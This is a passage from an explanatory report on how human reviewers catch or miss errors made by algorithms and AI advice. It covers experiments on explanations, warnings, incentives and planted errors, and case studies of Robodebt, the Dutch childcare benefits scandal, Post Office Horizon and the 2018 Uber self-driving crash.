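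About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10% outperformed it in accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. The Wisconsin comparison did not hold the release rate fixed in this way, so an algorithm that ranked defendants well could still do badly there by being too strict.

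If Angelova and colleagues' results apply elsewhere, abolishing overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. To keep the useful overrides, a court would have to measure each judge's results, which takes many cases and some way of estimating what would have happened if the people the judge detained had been released.

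## What helps reviewers catch errors

An organisation can change how its human reviewers work by giving them more information about the system's output, making them think before they accept it, or giving them a stronger reason to care about mistakes. It can also send them only some of the cases.

| What changes | Examples | Intended effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Explanations, warnings, accuracy ratings | The reviewer can tell which outputs to doubt | Wrong advice may become more convincing, or right advice less so |
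| Effort | Deciding before seeing the advice | The reviewer thinks about the case independently | Time, and attachment to a wrong first answer |
| Incentives | Accountability, bonuses, planted errors | Checking becomes worth the reviewer's while | Money, extra cases and unnecessary caution |
| Division of work | Letting the system decide when it is confident | Reviewers spend their time where they add most | Nobody sees the system's confident mistakes |

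People who become more suspicious of a system usually reject some of its good advice too, so judging a remedy requires counting those rejections as well as the errors reviewers catch. If a remedy leads reviewers to reverse an extra 30% of a system's wrong recommendations and an extra 1% of its right ones, the net effect depends heavily on how often the system is wrong.

| System's error rate | Extra errors corrected | Extra right recommendations reversed | Net effect |
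|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 600 | 80 | 520 fewer mistakes |
| 1 in 200 | 15 | About 100 | About 85 more mistakes |

Experimenters often design their systems to be wrong in a sixth to half of cases, so a remedy that works in an experiment could do harm when added to a very reliable system.

### Explanations

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Explanations did not improve them further, although they should help a reviewer see whether the system's reasons fit the case.

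Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations also did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose fictional patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were systematically biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, so a clinician could in principle notice that the model had relied on the wrong parts of the image.

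| AI's predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an unaided accuracy of 73.0%. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, and this difference could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may not have known what a strange heat map meant.

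Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task. They argued that people weigh these two efforts and accept the AI's answer if both seem like too much work. In five experiments with 731 participants, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy, but reduced over-reliance when it was hard, because following a marked path takes much less work than finding one. Explanations that were harder to use worked less well.

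Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives Vasconcelos's account of why an earlier experiment failed. An AI summarised a passage and explained its summary, but checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's answer.

In the checking formula used earlier, a good explanation lowers *c*, the cost of a check. When a system was wrong in 1 case in 200, a check cost $10 but was worth only $2. If an explanation cuts the cost to $1 and the check still detects 80% of errors, checking becomes worthwhile. A link to the contract clause that supports an AI's claim could do this, because a reviewer can read the clause in seconds. Verifying a paragraph that argues the contract is risky may take as long as reading the whole contract.

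### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can explain any recommendation in clear prose, which people tend to like. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found such narratives more convincing than the technical explanations alone in at least 90% of cases. The narratives also improved people's understanding of how the model reached its output. However, a convincing explanation helps a reviewer only if the recommendation is right.

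*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written narratives on real submissions to an innovation competition run by MIT Solve. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 early-stage projects. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each project, and some saw both the recommendation and a narrative giving the model's reasons. Four human experts provided the standard for judging the decisions.

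According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's account of the experiment, evaluators who did not see the AI's recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time, while those who saw them agreed about 75% of the time, with or without reasons. However, in an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), evaluators judging subjective criteria followed advice with narrative explanations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained advice.

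The versions differ on whether narrative advice was better than no advice. The 2025 conference abstract reports that both kinds of AI advice improved on unaided screening. A later version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an improvement only for the unexplained recommendations. In both versions, adding reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions.

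The reasons were especially persuasive when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators rejected more projects that the experts would have advanced, but also advanced fewer that the experts would have rejected. That might be a bad trade for a competition meant to find unusual ideas, while a bank looking for fraud might welcome the extra caution. The experts could also have been wrong about which projects were promising, since nobody knew yet which would succeed.

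A long explanation may also lead people to use less of their own knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers and saw either no AI reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Showing the reasoning increased their trust in the AI but reduced their use of information that the AI lacked. This is a serious drawback because such information is one of the main reasons to involve a person.

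### Why an explanation might increase trust too much

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied why explanations sometimes backfire. They asked 200 people to judge whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of each car had influenced the AI.

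On average, each participant changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones. The published correlations imply that people given explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes and 0.1 more helpful ones than people without them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The paper bases its main claim on a statistical model of how participants described the AI afterwards. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held either belief tended to make harmful changes more often. After allowing for these beliefs, those who found the AI more transparent made harmful changes less often. This estimated benefit (−0.26) was smaller than the estimated harm through the two beliefs (+0.43), so people who found the AI more transparent made harmful changes more often overall.

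This is a plausible account of why an explanation could both inform people and make them less careful. However, participants described the AI after making all 12 decisions, so those who had followed it may have called it competent to justify what they had done. Because the experiment randomised the explanations but not people's trust, it can't establish that trust caused the mistakes.

Explanations can also prompt people to override a system for the wrong reasons. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI used short biographies to predict whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted words related to gender rather than the job. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

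Some reviewers may prefer not to know the reasons for an AI's predictions. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants became more likely to override it. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An organisation that relies on explanations to expose discrimination therefore can't assume its staff will want to read them.

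### Warnings and training

A warning is meant to make reviewers more alert without telling them which outputs are wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three tests of such warnings using their invented-disease task. As before, the AI mislabelled one critical type of image, and participants later worked without it.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors on the critical images with AI | Errors after the AI was off |
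|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment provides stronger evidence for telling people a system's error rate than for wording it as failures rather than successes. The results favoured "20% wrong" over "80% correct", but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

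The second experiment found a clear benefit from a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment was designed to repeat this finding, but the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors as people working without AI.

Vicente and Matute emphasise that the warning in the third experiment helped once the AI was off, because warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never used it. However, the warned participants did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either. The results are compatible with a modest benefit, but they are weak evidence that a short message stops people from learning a system's bias.

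The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on the other images. This is only somewhat reassuring, because those images were so easy that people classified nearly all of them correctly with or without a warning. Distrusting an AI is riskier for a doctor who needs its help with a hard case.

People can also know a system's error rate without knowing which of its answers are wrong. In the first experiment, participants who weren't given an accuracy figure guessed afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they had still followed its wrong advice more than the other groups. The physicians' 20-hour course described earlier had the same limitation.

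Practising with actual failures may work better than hearing about them. In a small 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency but does not necessarily eliminate it.

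### A warning for each case

A more useful warning would identify the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

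This is one of the more promising results, because the traffic light shows physicians where to spend their time. But the trial is still a preprint, the interval includes quite small effects, and the design can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The overall score also combines errors avoided with any good advice that physicians rejected.

The planted errors may have been easier for other models to detect than the errors ChatGPT makes on its own. If a misleading detail in a patient's history leads ChatGPT to give wrong advice, the same detail may lead the three checking models to miss the error, and the physician would then see a green light beside the wrong advice. A hospital would need to test the ratings on naturally occurring errors before relying on them. It would also need to monitor whether physicians stop checking cases with green lights.

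### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also slow reviewers down to get them to think about the case themselves. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) called such designs cognitive forcing functions and tested three of them with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. In the first, participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. In the second, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

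Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Deciding first should work because reviewers can compare their own answer with the system's, and have a reason to look again if the two differ. It also prevents the deference seen in chatbot users who never form their own view.

People disliked the designs that helped most. These forcing functions required extra thought, even in the many cases where the AI was right and accepting its answer would have been quicker. They also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who do not, so they may be least useful to the reviewers who need them most.

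If a reviewer takes three minutes to judge a case unaided, judging 500 cases before seeing the system's output takes 25 hours. The organisation would then lose much of the time it hoped to save with the system. It could instead require a first judgement only when a mistake would be serious, or on a random sample of cases.

Deciding first can also lead people to reject good advice. In the worked example at the start, the reviewer made 6 harmful changes and 18 helpful ones, and got 83 of 100 answers right. If attachment to a first answer cut the harmful changes to 3 and the helpful ones to 14, the reviewer would look less biased but would get only 82 right. This is a particular concern for people who already give a system too little weight, as the radiologists did on average.

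Which decision takes extra effort also matters. Beck and colleagues' participants accepted more errors when they had to type a correction in order to disagree. Matschak and colleagues suggest the opposite, requiring reviewers to justify replacing their own first answer with the AI's. Their experiment did not test this requirement, which could also discourage reviewers from accepting useful corrections from the AI.

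### Accountability and pay

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in a simulated flight task. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not. What reviewers are told they must justify matters, because someone who expects questions only about speed has little reason to check.

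Students may respond to accountability more than professionals, who already have a duty to be careful. In an earlier study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who personally felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is only an association, so it doesn't show how an employer could create that feeling.

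Accountability can also make reviewers cautious in ways that mainly protect themselves. If managers investigate only overrides that go wrong, reviewers are safest agreeing with the system. Asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their decisions, including those where they agreed with the system, avoids this problem but takes time from both the reviewers and the people who question them.

Money can help too. Payment and feedback together roughly doubled how often Shaw and Nave's participants rejected a chatbot's wrong answers, and larger rewards reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating people to oversee an AI can become more expensive as the AI improves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

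Paying reviewers for good outcomes can become more expensive as a system's errors become rarer. Suppose an employer can't see whether a reviewer has checked a case, so it pays a bonus whenever the case turns out well. A check detects 80% of errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at $10. If the system is wrong in 1 case in 20, checking raises the chance of a good outcome by 4 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $250 to make checking worthwhile. If the system is wrong in 1 case in 200, checking raises the chance by only 0.4 points, and the bonus must be at least $2,500. The employer would also have to pay it in nearly every case, including those that nobody checked.

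Paying only for each error caught would cost much less, about $10 per case on average with either system. But the employer would have to verify every catch, and a diligent reviewer using the better system would go about 250 cases between bonuses.

### Planted errors and reliance drills

An organisation can give reviewers more errors to find by planting some. Airport security services do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. When a screener marks something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. It also records how many planted threats the screener found.

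Planting errors works partly because people search less well for things they rarely find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a laboratory version of baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Suppose a system is wrong in 5 out of 1,000 cases, and the organisation adds 25 cases with planted errors. The reviewer now meets an error in about 1 case in 34 instead of 1 in 200. In the earlier example, checking was worth the reviewer's effort only if more than 1 case in 40 contained an error, so it is now worthwhile if missing a planted error is as bad for the reviewer as missing a real one. The organisation has to review 2.5% more cases, create the errors and make sure that none of them affects a real person.

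Planted errors also provide something that ordinary records cannot, which is a known number of mistakes. The measure is

catch rate = planted errors caught / planted errors shown

A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 test errors has a catch rate of 80%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The organisation also needs to count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

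If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. Reviewers who caught 80% of planted errors and found 12 real ones have probably missed about 3. But test designers may find it easier to plant obvious slips than subtle misunderstandings. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 31% of the rule-based errors. If the real errors were that hard to spot, finding 12 would suggest that reviewers had missed about 27.

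Rosco Hunter and colleagues proposed in 2024 that organisations run "reliance drills", which test whether people notice deliberate mistakes in an AI's advice. The drills resemble the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. A drill's value as a measurement depends on people not knowing which cases are tests. A doctor who knows that a set of cases is a drill expects errors, has probably set aside time to look for them and knows someone is watching. The result shows how well the doctor can catch errors under those conditions, but it may greatly overstate how many they catch on a busy ward.

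Unannounced tests resemble normal work more closely, though reviewers may learn to recognise them if the same odd details keep appearing. Staff may also resent secret tests, especially if managers use them for punishment. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone the programme exists, keep the timing and content of each test secret, and reveal each test immediately afterwards. The software must also stop a planted error before anyone acts on it, which is easier with an X-ray of a suitcase than with a prescription on a ward.

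### Letting the system decide the cases it is confident about

The remaining remedy is to give reviewers fewer cases by letting the system decide those in which it is confident and leaving the rest to people. This was the most accurate arrangement in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment, and simulations with medical data have also produced large gains. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues developed a method that learns when to rely on an AI and when to defer to clinicians. On past mammograms from the UK, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with standard double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers calculated these results from existing decisions, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases the AI referred to them.

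The gain comes from people's limited time and from the harm they do when they override a system that is nearly always right. It is worth sending a case to a reviewer if

(system's error rate − error rate after review) × loss from an error > cost of review

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases, 8,000 with high confidence and 2,000 with low confidence. It gets 1% of the high-confidence cases and 25% of the low-confidence cases wrong. Reviewers reduce the error rate in the low-confidence cases to 15%. In the high-confidence cases, they correct 30% of the errors but wrongly reverse 0.5% of the right decisions. Each review costs $10 and each error costs $500.

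| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors in confident cases | Errors in uncertain cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 80 | 500 | $290,000 |
| People review everything | 10,000 | 96 | 300 | $298,000 |
| People review uncertain cases | 2,000 | 80 | 300 | $210,000 |

Reviewing everything costs more than using the system alone, because reviewers' time is expensive and they slightly worsen the results on cases where the system is confident. Reviewing only the uncertain cases produces the fewest errors. It should also reduce complacency, since a quarter of the outputs reviewers see are wrong and checking is clearly worthwhile.

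The drawback is that nobody reviews the 80 confident errors. Reviewers would have caught 24 of them, and the people affected might reasonably object that the organisation gave up this protection because reviewers were making other mistakes. An average loss of $500 is also the wrong basis for the decision if a confident error can lead to someone losing their life or their home.

Confidence scores are a poor guide to some of the worst errors. A system that predicts the wrong thing, as the hospital's health score did, can give misleading results with high confidence scores. Scores can also stay high on kinds of cases that were missing from the training data. The organisation therefore has to test whether cases with high confidence scores have few errors, and repeat the test when the system or its cases change.

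Random checks of the confident cases can reveal a large rise in the error rate, but they can easily miss a problem concentrated in a small group. If half of the 80 errors fell among 200 unusual cases, the system would get one in five of those cases wrong. A random sample of 160 confident cases would include only about four of the unusual ones, and probably at most one of those would be an error. An auditor who suspected this type of case could check 50 of them and expect to find about ten errors.

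## How organisations let automated errors persist

A reviewer who catches an error usually corrects only one case. The error will recur until someone with authority over the system changes the system. Official investigators have examined four failures in which an organisation could have corrected an error, or protected people from it, but did not.

| Case | Software | How long it lasted | People harmed |
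|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Data matching and simple arithmetic | July 2015 to November 2019 | More than 400,000 people with unlawful debts |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A machine-learning risk score, combined with harsh recovery rules | Rules from the mid-2000s to 2019; risk score from 2013 | Tens of thousands of parents, and their children |
| Post Office Horizon, Britain | Ordinary accounting software | Wrongful convictions from 1999 to 2015 | About 1,000 people convicted; thousands more lost money |
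| Uber test vehicle, Arizona | A driving system that used machine learning | About five months of testing with one operator per car | One pedestrian killed |

The human failures in Robodebt and Horizon are comparable to those involving AI systems, even though neither used machine learning. An official with a computed debt and an official with a model's risk score both have to decide whether to accept an output they did not produce. The type of software mainly affects how hard the fault is to find. Robodebt's error lasted more than four years even though anyone with a set of payslips could check its arithmetic.

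### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's records often show only annual earnings. Robodebt spread the reported income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Averaging makes it look as if the student earned A$800 every fortnight, which would cut the benefit by A$350. Over the 13 fortnights on the benefit, this produces a debt of A$4,550, although the student owes nothing. An expert who reported on averaging to the royal commission explains on Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

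Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement, according to passages from the commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reprints. Under Robodebt, averaging applied automatically unless the recipient supplied other information that the department accepted. The department wanted to reduce, and preferably end, its own staff's involvement because the predicted savings depended on doing so.

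Recipients therefore had to do the checking. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how people had to disprove a debt, often with bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, although the department could demand those records itself. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers.

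Many people had noticed the problem by then. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014 an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, objected that nobody had tested the proposal. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned that averaging might require a change in the law. LSJ reports that the responsible minister signed a document mentioning this possibility, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose how the department would use averaging. The royal commission found the proposal misleading. Cabinet could have stopped the scheme but lacked the information that would have given it a reason to.

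Frontline staff could see the errors but could not change the policy. A former employee quoted by Riotact (2023) said that colleagues had recognised averaging as illegal and unfair "from day one". Others told the commission that managers had not taken their concerns seriously, according to The Canberra Times. The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports that the department's head of customer compliance had learned by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than intended. In 2018 the department's secretary raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with its chief counsel, according to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026). The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared such a debt unlawful.

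Mortgage Business reported A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, or roughly A$4,000 for each of the more than 400,000 people affected. According to The New Daily (2024), the department collected over A$750 million of this, and in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. A later government counted more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

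### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and recovered any overpayment later. From 2013 it used a model to score which applications were most likely to be wrong. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, the model learned from past applications, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not tell them why an application had scored highly, so they did not know what to look for.

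The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit from a parent who could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs. A gap of a few hundred euros in the paperwork could therefore create a debt of €10,000 or more.

Risk scoring combined with a harsh rule can lead to discrimination even if officials judge every file in the same way. Suppose 10% of parents in each of two groups have made a small mistake in their paperwork. If the authority checks 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, it will impose a ruinous debt on 0.5% of the first group and 2% of the second. It will also find more mistakes in the second group, and a model trained on those results may keep rating that group as riskier.

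Courts and parliament could have stopped this, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A legal adviser at the tax authority warned in 2017 that officials had treated one large group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on her advice. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

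In 2024, a parliamentary inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"). The report concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to people and the law in a political climate that had hardened against fraud. A speech marking its publication acknowledged that nobody had acted on the warning signs (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

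### Post Office Horizon

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting system used in British post offices. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to make good any losses they were responsible for. When faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters pay it and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

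The law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters rarely had such evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults.

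The presumption has the same base-rate problem that Patriot crews faced. Suppose there are 12,000 branches, and each year the software creates a false shortfall in 1 branch in 1,000 while theft causes a real shortfall in 1 in 500. The software is free of this error in 99.9% of branches, yet 12 of the 36 shortfalls are false. A court that hears only about branches with shortfalls and trusts the software's general reliability would wrongly suspect one defendant in three.

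The Post Office and Fujitsu were in the best position to stop the prosecutions. Fujitsu's staff knew of faults and could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office still defended Horizon in a long civil case, until the High Court ruled in December 2019 that faults in the system could cause false shortfalls and had done so.

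In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, concluded that senior and more junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims*). In a Post Office statement (2025), its chair admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

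The evidence about what particular people knew is still incomplete. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that the other five volumes were some months away, partly because he must first give the people he criticises a chance to respond. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for those volumes before they recommend charges.

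### The Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

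The system detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid false alarms, the engineers had made it wait one second before any hard braking. They had also designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The car relied on the operator to intervene.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

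Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system during tests because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The operator in Tempe spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. If two operators had each looked away a third of the time, independently of each other, both would have been looking away only a ninth of the time. Two people might each rely on the other to watch, but the NTSB noted that a colleague can also remind an operator of the job.

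Uber's supervisors could have discovered the phone use from a camera inside the car, but they rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Because these checks were not random, they don't show how common phone use was, but they gave managers a reason to review more recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and the company had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017.

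The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Within nine months of the crash, the unit had restored the second operator, installed a camera that sounded an alert when the operator looked away, and found a way to keep Volvo's braking system on. This suggests it could have taken such precautions before anyone died.

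### Why local corrections didn't change the system

In each case, someone knew enough to doubt the system, but the organisation had reasons not to look further. One reason was pressure to process more cases. The Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt that human review would have reduced. Uber wanted to run more test cars, which was easier with one operator in each. At the Post Office, protecting Horizon's reputation probably mattered more than speed.

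Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to defer to a system. He also reports that, in his own experiments, people relied increasingly on tools that gave direct answers and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. An organisation that measures only speed would count the increased reliance as a success and miss the decline in error detection.

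Errors also did little harm to the people who ran these systems. The earlier checking formula treats an undetected error as a loss, but to the department that ran Robodebt it looked like a gain. An A$100 check that revealed the student's A$4,550 debt was false would have saved the student A$4,550 but left the department A$4,650 further from its savings target. Similarly, a subpostmaster who paid a false shortfall was giving the Post Office money it wasn't owed. Uber's tests endangered pedestrians who had never agreed to take part.

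The institutions eventually bore some of these costs. By the time the Post Office published its announcement *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 Horizon victims had received a total of more than £1.2 billion. But the payments came years after the decisions that caused the harm, and taxpayers funded most of them, so the prospect of paying gave managers at the time little incentive to check for errors.

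Organisations also tended to treat each complaint as a dispute about one person. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard Australian welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them. Correcting a complainant's debt can even help a bad system survive, because the person most able to challenge the policy is no longer part of the dispute.

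A low complaint rate is weak evidence that a system works, because many people with valid complaints never appeal. Suppose a department sends 20,000 debt notices a week and 2% of recipients successfully contest them. A manager might conclude that the other 98% of notices were right. If half of the debts were wrong, checking 100 randomly chosen debts against payslips would reveal about 50 errors in a few days.

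The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several ways to get this kind of evidence to people who can act on it. Frontline staff would have better ways to give feedback, senior managers would spend time in frontline jobs, and a new system would alert senior officials to important tribunal decisions. The Commission also recommended that the government publish the rules of its automated systems and consider giving an independent body the power to audit those systems. A legal duty to have a person review each decision would not be enough to get the evidence to the right people, since the reviewer may have no say over the system.

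Like the Patriot and Aegis cases, these four came to investigators' attention because they ended badly, so they can show how errors persist but not how often they do.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it may, by accident or by design, take more of the blame than their control over it justifies. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2016), names this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of her work by EPIC, a network of ethnographers.

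An organisation can put a human in the loop without giving them the means to catch errors. It may ask a reviewer to check 500 decisions a day, with little information and no power to change the system, and still record them as the person who approved each one. If something goes wrong, the reviewer can then be blamed.

An *Observer* column reproduced on Memex applies the idea to the operator in the Uber crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

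However, she is not a clear example of someone blamed for a failure outside her control. She was employed and trained to monitor the road, and she could probably have prevented the crash if she had not been watching television. It is fair to hold her responsible, but this doesn't excuse the company for relying on a single person to stay alert with almost no supervision.

Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, criticises the NTSB for calling the operator's inattention the "probable cause" and the company's failings merely "contributing". The distinction seems hard to justify as a matter of cause and effect, because an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash, and so would Volvo's braking system in most of the simulations. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, though, and its chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of both the car and the operator "symptoms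 of a deeper problem", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*.

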